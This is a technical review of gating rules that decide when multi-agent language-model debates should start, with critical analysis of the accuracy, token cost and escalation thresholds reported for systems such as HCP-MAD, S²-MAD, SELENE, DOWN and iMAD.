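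Agents rarely changed their answers, whatever they reported. Their final options matched their initial ones in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons. Part of the explanation is that the label refers to the peer's latest message. In one debate about university education, GPT-5.6 Terra labelled its reply "strongly agree" because it shared Inkling's conclusion, but criticised two of Inkling's reasons. Inkling accepted the criticism, revised its explanation and kept its answer.

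One pattern of labels was associated with changed answers. When a peer leaned towards disagreement and the agent then reported strong agreement with that criticism, the agent switched options every time in the same-model and same-family pairs, and 55 per cent of the time in the mixed pairs. Each committee had only 16 to 20 such turns. When the agent kept disagreeing, it switched at most 3.1 per cent of the time. An explicit concession may therefore be informative, but a gate can detect a switch more simply by comparing the agent's old and new options.

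Once the two open-weight models had stated an answer, their token probabilities also hardly moved. Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option a probability of 46 per cent when given only the question, and 93 per cent when next given the question, its own answer and the discussion. Qian attributes this jump to having stated an answer rather than to the debate. Criticism lowered Qwen's support for the wording of its earlier position, usually from "completely agree" to "mostly agree", but Inkling's support barely changed.

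Qian also privately instructed some agents to oppose a peer's central conclusion. The share of recipients who replied with "leaning disagree" rose from 25.7 to 76.0 per cent, but the share who changed their option rose only from 6.4 to 7.7 per cent. A developer who forces disagreement may therefore see agents express much more of it while giving nearly the same answers.

Opinion questions cannot show whether keeping an answer was a mistake, or whether the arguments would have corrected a factual error. Agents may also behave differently when an argument contains a calculation they can check. In Nguyen and colleagues' medical consultations, most lone dissenters joined the majority, whereas Qian found that answers were stable. The studies also differed in other ways, including the models, the prompts and the presence of a majority, so the type of question may not be the cause. Qian's agents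 also often had little to resolve, since most replies reported strong agreement even without a friendly instruction.

### Asking another model to judge agreement

A developer can avoid relying on self-reports by having a separate model read the discussion. Qian's test is encouraging for recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same agreement label to 44 of 50 sampled replies, and a human check matched Gemini's label on 43.

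Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Common Ground*, tested six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, on the related task of deciding whether a text was for or against a proposition. Accuracy ranged from 73 to 93 per cent on short claims about clearly worded topics, and from 43 to 67 per cent on online debate posts with little context.

Judging whether two agents agree is harder, because the judge must compare two positions. Suppose there are only two possible positions and the judge's errors on the two texts are independent. A judge that classifies 93 per cent of texts correctly would then be right about agreement 87 per cent of the time, including the cases where it misclassifies both texts and the errors cancel out. With 67 per cent accuracy, it would be right about agreement only 56 per cent of the time.

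Heller and colleagues also used the models to decide when two agents in a simulated meeting had agreed. GPT-4 gave five decisions by each model a score out of ten. The average was 10 for GPT-4 itself, 9.6 for both Llama 3 70B and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, and 2 for Mixtral 8x7B. These scores are weak evidence of accuracy because they cover few decisions, reward correct formatting and include GPT-4's assessment of its own work.

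Seeing a discussion can change how a judge rates the quality of an answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models rate identical answers from 1 to 5, with and without statements from six named peers. The peers' statements were all correct, all wrong or evenly mixed. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings after seeing correct peers and lower ratings after seeing wrong ones. Ratings from GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B shifted the other way, and those from Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed.

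A developer cannot correct for the discussion's effect on ratings by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for every judge. The peers were scripted, and longer real debates might have different effects. Hiding the discussion avoids this problem but does not make the judges reliable. Without an answer key, which a gate never has, the four open-weight judges rated known correct answers 4 or 5 only 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 97.5 per cent with one.

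### Deciding when to ask for help

Whether a model asks for help depends on its confidence and on how much certainty it requires before acting alone. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, separated the two. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four answer choices each, then repeated the questions with the option to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6 per cent of the questions in the second run, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent on all questions in the first run. Every question had a correct answer choice, although the prompt warned that some might not.

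Token confidence from the first run was a much better predictor than question difficulty of whether GPT-4o would decline a question. The model's behaviour matched a confidence threshold of about 77 per cent, at which it was equally likely to answer or decline. Stated confidence also helped predict when all four models tested would decline, although it separated right from wrong answers less well than token confidence did.

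To test whether low confidence causes models to decline questions, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B by adding or subtracting a pattern that distinguishes high-confidence questions from low-confidence ones. The model declined 66.5 per cent of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0 per cent at the highest. Models therefore use internal confidence to decide whether to answer, but the prompt also matters. The prompt used to tell GPT-4o to seek advice below a given confidence level had almost no effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded it.

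DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compared the thresholds of eight models. Each model predicted a human decision or outcome, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act on its prediction or *escalate* it to a person. The best threshold depends on costs. If p is the chance that the prediction is right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Escalating is cheaper when

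p < 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error).

If an error is four times as bad as escalating, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75 per cent.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models how accurate a simple rule had been on similar cases, and varied that accuracy. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The table gives these thresholds.

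| Company | Thresholds |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-9B: 56%; Qwen3.5-397B: 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini: 53%; GPT-5-nano: 91% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 92%; Llama 3.3 70B: above 100% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B: 85%; Mixtral 8x7B: above 100% |

A figure above 100 means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the rule were always right. The thresholds differ greatly within both the Qwen and GPT-5 families, and larger models do not consistently escalate more or less often than smaller ones. Replacing a model with a newer or larger one could therefore change how often a gate starts a debate, even if the prompt stays the same.

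The researchers also removed the accuracy information and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80 per cent, close to its real accuracy of 78 per cent. But it was up to 38 points too low for some groups of loan applications and up to 27 points too high for some groups of online comments. These errors cancelled out in the average, but they would make GPT-5-mini escalate too often on the loan applications and too rarely on the comments.

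DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the thresholds for cases where an error is four times as bad as escalating. The table shows the percentage of decisions that matched the best policy.

| Intervention | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| State the costs in the prompt | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| Allow more reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Both | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Training worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made almost perfect decisions, even on a type of task it hadn't been trained on.

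This success depends on including the accuracy in the prompt, and a debate gate usually doesn't have that figure. Without it, the trained model produced an unfounded, optimistic figure, and its decisions matched the best policy only about 84 per cent of the time across a range of penalties. When an error was penalized four times as heavily as escalating, the match fell to between 48 and 68 per cent. Training taught the model to apply the rule correctly, but not to estimate how likely it was to be right.

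The cost rule also assumes that escalation resolves the question, which a debate may not do. If a debate corrects a wrong answer with probability q and corrupts a right one with probability r, it is worth starting only when

(1 − p)q − pr > cost of the debate / cost of an error.

In Hu and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 8B, debate corrected 26 per cent of wrong votes and made 31 per cent of right ones wrong. If those rates were the same at every confidence level, debate would reduce errors only when the original answer had less than a 46 per cent chance of being right.

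## Starting a debate when answers differ

A gate that compares answers does not rely on agents to judge themselves, but it needs at least two answers to every question before it can act. In Nguyen and colleagues' medical tests, the early exit needed three answers and the four-of-five gate needed five. HCP-MAD needs only two.

### HCP-MAD: a pair, a debate and a vote

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Consensus-Progressive Reasoning for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, built HCP-MAD around two different models, which were Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B in the main tests. The rule is:

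```
a, b = first answers from agents 1 and 2
if a == b: return a

swaps = stalls = 0
repeat up to 3 times:
    new_a, new_b = answers after each agent reads both latest replies
    if new_a == new_b: return new_a
    swaps  = swaps + 1  if new_a == b and new_b == a, else 0
    stalls = stalls + 1 if new_a == a and new_b == b, else 0
    a, b = new_a, new_b
    if swaps == 2 or stalls == 2: leave the loop

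return the weighted vote of 5 further agents
```

In a swap, each agent adopts the other's previous answer, and in a stall, or deadlock, both keep their own. The debate ends after two swaps or two stalls in a row, but it is limited to three exchanges anyway, so stopping early saves at most one exchange. Agents are instructed to change their answer only if they find a specific error in their own reasoning.

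If the pair never agrees, two new agents answer from scratch, and three reviewers read a summary of the debate before answering. Each vote counts as 1, except that the two independent agents' votes count as 4/3 each if they match. Three reviewers who agree on a different answer still outvote them, by 3 to 2.67. The extra weight therefore matters only when two reviewers back one rival answer and the third backs another, which would otherwise be a tie.

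One GPQA question, about which pair of stars is bright enough for two astronomical instruments to detect, went through all three stages. The correct answer is D.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | B | D | They differ, so a debate starts |
| Exchange 1 | D | B | One swap |
| Exchange 2 | A | D | The swap count returns to zero |
| Exchange 3 | C | B | The debate reaches its limit |

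The independent agents then chose D and B, and all three reviewers chose D, so D won by four votes to one. Neither original agent had the right answer at the end of the debate, although one had given it at every earlier step. The system generated 13 answers and a summary for this question.

### Results, and the errors that agreement lets through

The table gives accuracy in per cent. For self-consistency and ordinary debate, it shows the better of the two models' scores. DOWN is the confidence gate from *Debate Only When Necessary*.

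| Test | Questions | Self-consistency, three samples | Debate, one model | DOWN | HCP-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1,474 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 85.2 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| GPQA | 198 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 82.4 | 82.2 | 80.8 | 85.2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.2 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 254 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 84.7 | 88.6 |

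HCP-MAD averaged 82.5 per cent and used 2,137 tokens per question. DOWN averaged 80.1 per cent with 2,638 tokens, and self-consistency with Qwen averaged 78.1 per cent with 1,376. A newer pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 87.1 per cent under HCP-MAD, and self-consistency with GPT-4.1 mini averaged 85.3 per cent.

These comparisons leave some doubt about what the gate contributes. Self-consistency used fewer tokens and only one model, and HCP-MAD was not compared with a plain vote over both models' answers at the same budget. The GPQA result is also fragile, since raising the round setting from four to six lowered accuracy from 54.0 to 50.0 per cent, a drop larger than HCP-MAD's lead over DOWN.

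On MMLU, most questions stopped at the first stage:

| Where the question ended | Share of questions (%) | Right (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers matched | 80.1 | 92.2 | 980 |
| Pair debate | 14.3 | 64.3 | 5,695 |
| Vote | 5.6 | 62.2 | 6,736 |

About 93 of the 1,181 matching answers were wrong. That is 6.3 per cent of all questions and nearly half of the system's final errors.

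For their benchmarks as a group, Liu and colleagues report that agreed answers were right more than 76 per cent of the time, and they treat this as evidence that agreement is a reliable reason to stop. But at 76 per cent, almost one accepted answer in four is wrong. If a gate accepts a share s of questions and a share a of those answers are right, the whole system's accuracy cannot exceed

1 − s(1 − a).

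When half of the questions are accepted without debate and 76 per cent of those answers are correct, overall accuracy can reach at most 88 per cent, even if debate gets all the other questions right. On MMLU, this ceiling was 93.7 per cent.

Debate would not have fixed all of these errors. When Liu and colleagues sent matching answers to debate as well, MMLU accuracy rose by only 0.06 points, or about one question, while the number of tokens doubled. GPQA accuracy fell by 2.5 points, or five questions. Debate may have corrected some of the errors the agents agreed on and changed a similar number of right answers to wrong ones, but debating everything brought little net benefit.

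### S²-MAD: skipping repeated views

HCP-MAD makes one decision for both agents, while S²-MAD, the system for which Zeng and colleagues derived their token formula, decides for each agent in every round. S²-MAD divides the agents into groups and compares their final answers. An agent discards any reply whose answer matches its own or one it has already received. If no replies remain, the agent makes no call in that round; otherwise, it reads them and answers again. After two rounds, the groups exchange summaries, which go through the same filter.

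Suppose three agents in one group calculate how many pieces of laundry a hotel has, and answer 1,200, 720 and 1,200. In an ordinary debate, each agent would read both of the others' solutions. Here, the two agents that answered 1,200 read only the 720 solution, and the agent that answered 720 reads only one of the 1,200 solutions.

All three still take part, as does every member of any divided group in its first exchange, because each has at least one peer with a different answer. In that exchange, the rule works like a unanimity gate for each group. It saves tokens by skipping groups that already agree and removing duplicate replies.

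The table shows results for GPT-4 with five agents and four rounds, including the round of independent answers. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, with thousands of tokens per question in brackets.

| Test | Single answer | Vote over 40 answers | Full debate | S²-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.8 (0.4) | 94.3 (15.2) | 93.3 (50.4) | 94.2 (2.8) |
| MATH | 73.0 (0.7) | 81.0 (27.9) | 78.7 (70.9) | 77.3 (11.2) |
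| MMLU | 83.7 (0.4) | 88.4 (15.4) | 90.8 (61.7) | 88.1 (4.7) |
| GPQA | 47.2 (2.2) | 53.0 (90.0) | 59.7 (109.6) | 60.8 (27.1) |

S²-MAD used 75 to 94 per cent fewer tokens than full debate. Zeng and colleagues reported an accuracy loss below 2 per cent, but it was 2.7 points for GPT-4 on MMLU and 3.7 points for GPT-4o on MATH. The baseline of forty votes also uses many tokens. On GSM8K, S²-MAD used about as many tokens as seven independent GPT-4 answers, and a vote over seven might have done as well.

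In a separate GSM8K test with GPT-3.5, removing the filter on repeated views raised accuracy from 85.6 to 87.6 per cent but nearly tripled the number of tokens. Repeated views may help because they show an agent how many of its peers support each view.

S²-MAD did worse in a later comparison with six agents built on three small models. *Group Perspective Matters* reports that S²-MAD averaged 48.0 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA, compared with 58.0 per cent for a debate with a fixed star-shaped communication pattern. S²-MAD used 27 per cent fewer tokens.

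### SELENE: adding a check on confidence

A gate that compares only answers never debates a unanimous one. Verma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SELENE*, therefore added a second trigger. Their system, developed at Amazon, starts a debate if either of two scores passes a threshold:

- *Disagreement in meaning* is the average distance between embeddings of the agents' reasoning and answers.
- *Confidence mismatch* is the average gap between each agent's stated confidence and a number derived from the probability it gave its answer.

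If both scores are low, one model call judges the answer. Otherwise, the agents debate for up to about three rounds. The system then judges each answer three times, each time with the evidence reworded or partly left out.

The mismatch score could catch agents that agree too confidently on a wrong answer, but the published formula can give a large mismatch where there is none. It converts an answer's log-probability ℓ with σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), which equals p/(1 + p) for an answer with probability p and so never exceeds 0.5. An agent that gives its answer a probability of 90 per cent and also states 90 per cent confidence should have no mismatch, but the formula gives 0.9 − 0.47 = 0.43. In one of the paper's examples, a mismatch of 0.42 starts a debate. If the software follows the formula, the score mostly measures high stated confidence.

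The main tests used GPT-4 Turbo on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and CosmosQA, which tests common sense. CFMAD, an earlier system, runs a debate on every question.

| Method | BoolQ (%) | CosmosQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 71.8 | 61.3 |
| Self-consistency | 80.8 | 70.0 |
| CFMAD | 83.8 | 74.3 |
| SELENE | 84.9 | 75.5 |

SELENE used about half as many tokens as CFMAD. Its higher accuracy probably comes from the repeated judging, since the gate on its own slightly reduced accuracy.

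The gate also seems poor at choosing which questions to skip. It skipped 58 per cent of BoolQ questions. These should have been the easy ones, but 82.1 per cent of their answers were right, which is lower than SELENE's overall accuracy. If both accuracy figures describe the same run, about 89 per cent of the debated questions ended up with right answers.

Verma and colleagues report that the gate uses 1.4 times as much compute as a single answer on BoolQ. That figure is hard to reconcile with the gate's design, in which at least two agents answer every question and a judge reads the result. This should take more than twice the compute of a single answer, unless the single-answer baseline wrote much longer replies.

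### How many agents, and how much agreement

The number of agents and the agreement threshold are best considered together. The results below for each rule assume that each agent is right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions, that errors are independent, and that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options.

| Agreement needed to skip debate | Questions debated (%) | Wrong answers accepted (% of all questions) |
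|---|---|---|
| Two of two | 35 | 1.3 |
| Two of three | 7 | 3.8 |
| Three of three | 49 | 0.09 |
| Four of five | 26 | 0.03 |
| Five of five | 67 | Below 0.001 |

Adding agents while requiring unanimity reduces missed debates, because more agents have to make the same mistake, but it increases needless ones, because one agent's mistake is enough to start a debate. Requiring only a majority to agree has the opposite effect. Requiring four of five agents to agree looks better than requiring two of two on both counts, but it requires three more answers on every question.

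Every rule in the table accepts errors that all the agents share, which makes the differences in the last column less important in practice.

A small difference in the threshold can change how many agents must agree. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *ARMOR-MAD*, used GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus as three agents and skipped debate when the leading answer's share was at least 0.67. They describe this as two of three agreeing, but two thirds is slightly less than 0.67, so the rule as written requires all three. The results also suggest that the rule required unanimity, since it triggered debate on 83 per cent of the hardest MATH problems, and three agents would be unlikely to give three different answers that often.

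The table compares what the gates accepted. The ARMOR-MAD figures come from only 200 questions per test.

| System and test | Accepted without debate (%) | Accepted answers that were right (%) | Wrong answers accepted (% of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCP-MAD, MMLU | 80.1 | 92.2 | 6.3 |
| ARMOR-MAD, MMLU | 75.0 | 95.3 | 3.5 |
| ARMOR-MAD, GSM8K | 89.5 | 99.4 | 0.5 |
| ARMOR-MAD, MMLU-Pro | 40.5 | 96.3 | 1.5 |
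| ARMOR-MAD, hardest MATH problems | 17.0 | 91.2 | 1.5 |
| SELENE, BoolQ | 58 | 82.1 | 10.4 |
| SELENE, CosmosQA | 43 | 73.2 | 11.5 |

In the two MMLU rows, three agents accepted fewer answers and fewer errors than two, as expected, though the models and questions also differed. ARMOR-MAD was 2.0 to 7.5 points more accurate than debating every question with the same three models, and 2.5 to 15 points more accurate than a vote over their first answers. The reduction in tokens varied by test and was only 10 per cent on the hardest MATH problems, where most questions went to debate.

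Answer formatting also affected this gate. When Niu and Zhang stopped asking for a structured final answer on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 96.5 to 89.5 per cent. They attribute the drop to inconsistent number formats, which made matching answers look different and triggered needless debates.

### One model or several

Using different models reduces missed debates but can cause needless ones when a weaker model disagrees with a right answer. In HCP-MAD, replacing the pair of different models with two copies of one model lowered accuracy from 86.3 to 82.8 per cent on MMLU and from 54.0 to 48.0 per cent on GPQA. This comparison covers the whole system, so some of the loss may have come from the debate itself rather than the decision to start one.

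Repeated samples from one model are a weaker check. In Ding's data, students tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA questions using prompts they had written themselves. On 28 per cent of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every student who tested it on them.

Disagreement between two models can also trigger a debate on tasks without answer options. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), two teams built on different models each translate a written problem into a mathematical optimisation program and solve it. A debate starts if either program fails or if their optimal values differ. Running the programs catches some faults that comparing the text would miss, but two wrong programs that produce the same value don't trigger a debate.

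When final answers differ, *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) finds the first step where the agents' reasoning conflicts and restricts the debate to the steps leading up to it. Needless debates then use less compute, but they start just as often.

### Reducing the fixed price

If the two opening answers were about as long on disputed questions as on agreed ones, they accounted for roughly half of HCP-MAD's tokens on MMLU, and better debate rules cannot reduce that half.

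A second model can instead read the first model's answer without writing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how much the answer surprises the second model. If that model gives the answer's tokens probabilities p₁ to p_T, the score is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ).

The score is 10 if the second model gives two tokens probabilities of 50 and 2 per cent, and 1 if it gives both 100 per cent. Reading an existing answer is faster than writing a new one because a model can process all the tokens it reads at once but has to write new ones one at a time.

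On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 73 for finding wrong answers, compared with 59 for the first model's own token uncertainty. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters. The score did not always do better, however. On general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B's surprise at Llama-3-8B's answers had an AUROC of 77, compared with 89 for Llama's own token probabilities. Comparing two written answers works better still, according to Gorbett and Jana, but takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as reading one. A developer could use the score to decide when to generate a second answer, but might miss wrong answers to which both models assign high probability.

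*Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that skips the second answer on some questions. Before the helper agent writes anything, the system uses the receiving agent's token confidence to decide whether that agent needs to wait for the helper's message. S²-MAD decides after the other agents have written their replies, so it saves only later calls.

To set the threshold, they run the system with and without the message on a sample of questions and count how often skipping the message changes the answer. They accept a threshold only if a statistical test shows that the answer would change on fewer than 5 per cent of the questions where the message is skipped. Even if no answer changes, the test requires at least 135 such questions in the sample. It needs no answer key, because it only compares the system's own answers.

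In four experiments where written messages improved accuracy, the system skipped 59 to 80 per cent of the messages and kept an estimated 76 to 95 per cent of the improvement. In a three-agent system, it skipped the answer-checking agent on 39.9 per cent of questions and kept 12.55 points of a 12.80-point gain. No threshold passed the test on GSM8K, so the system always waited for the message there. Passing the test means skipping the message rarely changes the answer, but the answer could be wrong either way.

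## Starting a debate when one agent is unsure

A gate can decide whether to start a debate from the first agent's answer alone, without generating a second. If the first agent seems sure, the system returns its answer after one model call. Otherwise it starts a debate, which with three agents and one exchange adds five calls: two for the other agents' first answers and three for everyone's revised ones. If a share s of questions goes to debate, the system averages 1 + 5s calls. At 10 per cent that is 1.5 calls, fewer than the two that HCP-MAD makes before it can compare answers.

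When only one agent has answered, the decision to start a debate has to depend on signs of doubt in that answer, either in its token probabilities or in its wording.

### DOWN: the average token probability

DOWN, the system that Eo and colleagues built, has the first agent explain its reasoning and give an answer. It then averages the probabilities that the model gave to all n tokens of the reply:

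c = (1/n) Σ pₜ

If the agent's confidence c is above a threshold θ, DOWN returns its answer. Otherwise, it starts a debate in which each agent also sees the others' confidence scores, then takes a majority vote or makes one more call to a judge. When a model's token probabilities are not available, DOWN uses the confidence the model states.

Averaging token probabilities over the whole reply can hide a model's doubt about its final answer. Suppose a reply has 199 tokens of reasoning with an average probability of 95 per cent, and the model then picks its final answer letter with a probability of only 40 per cent. The average is still 94.7 per cent. Eo and colleagues considered thresholds of 70, 80 and 90 per cent, and this reply would not trigger a debate under any of them.

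To choose among thresholds, they give each one the score

Â + Ŝ − 15P.

Here Â is the system's accuracy and Ŝ is the share of questions that skip debate, both rescaled so that the worst threshold gets 0 and the best gets 1. The penalty P applies if a threshold skips fewer than 10 or more than 90 per cent of questions, or if its accuracy is clearly below the best accuracy. The table shows the scores for Llama-3.1 8B on StrategyQA, a set of 229 yes-or-no questions that require unstated reasoning steps.

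| Threshold | Right answers | Accuracy (%) | Average calls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 160 | 69.9 | 1.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 163 | 71.2 | 2.53 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 164 | 71.6 | 3.53 | 1.00 |

Rescaling gives a difference of four questions the same weight as the difference between 1.20 and 3.53 calls. The accuracy penalty does not apply here, because it would start only if accuracy fell below about 66.5 per cent.

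Eo and colleagues seem to have chosen the threshold using the test questions. Putting the test accuracies and call counts into the formula reproduces the scores for the two higher thresholds to within about 0.01. A developer with a new task would need labelled questions to choose a threshold this way, and could expect somewhat worse results on questions not used to choose it.

### Checking DOWN's gains against its calls

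When DOWN skips a debate, it returns the first agent's answer unchanged, so the number of right answers it gains over that agent cannot exceed the number of debates it holds. The table uses the call counts to check this limit on MUSR (756 questions about longer stories, such as murder mysteries) for the version of DOWN that ends in a vote.

| Model | Single agent (%) | DOWN (%) | Average calls | Debates implied | Extra right answers |
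|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 43.0 | 45.5 | 1.50 | 76 | 19 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.1 | 53.7 | 1.48 | 73 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.8 | 57.1 | 1.80 | 121 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 56.3 | 57.8 | 1.02 | 3 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 57.8 | 59.4 | 1.28 | 42 | 12 |

With Llama-3.3 70B, DOWN held about three debates but got 11 more answers right than the single-agent baseline, so at least eight of those gains did not come from debate. Similarly, on StrategyQA, it gained five right answers with about three debates. The baseline must have given different answers from DOWN's first agent, perhaps because the prompts differed.

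That difference could also affect the other rows. For Ministral, DOWN's gain would require debates to correct 20 more answers than they corrupted, out of only 73. But debating every question with the same model scored 48.5 per cent, below the single agent's 51.1. A good gate could produce both results, but a shift in the first answers would explain the gain more simply.

DOWN's results on StrategyQA were mixed. With Llama-3.1 8B, it got 163 questions right, and a single agent got 162 with less than half the calls. With Qwen-2.5 72B, DOWN got 77.7 per cent right, slightly less than the single agent (78.4 per cent) and the full debate (79.9 per cent).

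The gate may still make debates less likely to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Eo and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9 to get more debates, then looked at the StrategyQA answers that changed. With Llama-3.3 70B, 87 per cent of the changes under DOWN were corrections, compared with 40 per cent in ordinary debate. DOWN also did better with GPT-4o mini and Qwen, but worse with a mixed panel of all three models, where 53 per cent of its changes were corrections, compared with 69 per cent in ordinary debate.

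DOWN differs from ordinary debate in two ways. It has a gate that starts a debate only when an agent is unsure, and it shows agents one another's confidence scores. Removing those scores from the debates cut Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on StrategyQA from 71.2 to 68.1 per cent, a loss of seven questions. The gate had a smaller effect in the same test, although both effects were small.

Eo and colleagues report a temperature of 0, so debates among copies of one model may have involved little disagreement.

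### iMAD: looking for hesitation in the text

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, argue that confidence scores are a poor basis for deciding when to start a debate. In their plots, the scores of both right and wrong answers clustered near the top of the scale, and wrong answers sometimes scored higher than right ones. Replies full of hedges, contradictions or shallow reasoning could also get high scores.

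Their gate looks for those features directly. It works in four steps:

1. The agent answers the question and explains its reasoning. The same prompt then requires it to argue against its own answer, make a final choice and state its confidence in both arguments.
2. A program calculates 41 features of the question, the reasoning and the self-criticism. They include length, readability, grammatical complexity, counts of nouns and verbs, and words that signal hedging or contrast.
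3. A small neural network combines these features with the stated confidence into a score p between 0 and 1.
4. If p is below 0.7, the system starts a debate. One agent defends the answer, another challenges it, and a judge decides after each round whether to continue, up to a limit of five rounds.

The first step takes only one call, so the gate requires little more computation than an ordinary answer. Fan and colleagues trained the network on PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research) and GQA (questions about images), then tested it on six other datasets without further training. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the agents in these tests.

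They also ran a debate on every question to see what a gate could achieve. The second and third columns of the table show how often debate corrected or corrupted the single agent's answer. The other columns show which debates iMAD started. All figures are percentages of all questions.

| Test | Debate corrects | Debate corrupts | iMAD starts a debate | Corrections in those debates | Corruptions in those debates |
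|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 11.9 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| MMLU | 6.9 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 14.0 | 21.9 | 16.2 | 2.7 |
| OKVQA (images) | 4.9 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| VQA-v2 (images) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| ScienceQA (images) | 7.9 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 0.9 |

Here the accuracy gains do match the net effect of the debates. On MedQA, for example, the gate's debates corrected 7.1 per cent of answers and turned 1.7 per cent from right to wrong, a net gain of 5.4 points, which equals the rise in overall accuracy from 76.6 to 82.0 per cent. About half of the debates the gate started on MedQA and MMLU corrected an answer, and about three quarters did on GSM8K.

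Fan and colleagues also report that up to 95.9 per cent of the gate's decisions were beneficial. That figure comes from OKVQA, where debate would correct only 4.9 per cent of answers, so a gate that never started a debate would score 95.1 per cent. On MMLU, never debating would score 93.1 per cent and iMAD scores 92.4, even though iMAD's answers are more accurate. The measure counts a needless debate and a missed correction equally.

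### How iMAD compares with DOWN

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with average tokens per question in brackets.

| Test | Single answer | Debate on every question | DOWN | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6 (653) | 81.9 (4,034) | 79.2 (1,161) | 82.0 (1,300) |
| MMLU | 86.8 (764) | 89.5 (3,348) | 88.3 (901) | 89.2 (1,010) |
| GSM8K | 71.3 (618) | 76.4 (3,446) | 72.6 (812) | 84.8 (1,025) |
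| OKVQA | 88.3 (1,945) | 89.8 (7,803) | 88.1 (2,344) | 90.3 (2,601) |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5 (2,245) | 81.0 (8,796) | 78.6 (3,262) | 81.3 (3,489) |
| ScienceQA | 86.0 (1,720) | 89.4 (6,777) | 87.0 (2,519) | 90.8 (2,893) |

iMAD beat DOWN on all six tests, by 0.9 to 12.2 points, and used 7 to 26 per cent more tokens. It also matched or beat a debate on every question except on MMLU.

The comparison sets DOWN's threshold to 0.8 on every test, because choosing a better one would have required labelled questions from that test. This fairly represents using DOWN on a new task without any labels. However, it does not show that iMAD's 41 features are better than a confidence score, because iMAD also had a training stage and DOWN did not. A comparison with a confidence threshold fitted to the PubMedQA and GQA questions used to train iMAD would have been more informative.

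The large gain on GSM8K also calls for caution, because Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 71.3 per cent on these grade-school problems when answering alone. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.3 per cent on a sample of them in the test by Hu and colleagues. Fan and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions. If so, part of the gain could come from giving the model a second chance to finish.

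### Wrong answers and answers that debate can fix

Fan and colleagues want their gate to find wrong answers that debate would correct, but they train it to predict only whether the single agent's answer was right. On MedQA, debate corrected 11.9 per cent of all answers and left another 11.5 per cent wrong, so even a gate that predicted correctness perfectly would waste almost half of its debates.

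The training objective does not resolve this. With the published settings, its main part is the following loss, which training tries to make small:

- for a right answer, −(1 − p)² log p
- for a wrong answer, −2p² log(1 − p).

A wrong answer with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 3.7, while a right answer with a score of 0.1 has half that loss. Training therefore pushes the network especially hard to avoid giving wrong answers high scores, whether or not debate could fix those answers. A second part of the objective uses a separate hesitation score. Fan and colleagues describe this part as a penalty for being confident about wrong answers, but the formula penalises high hesitation on those answers, which seems to be the reverse.

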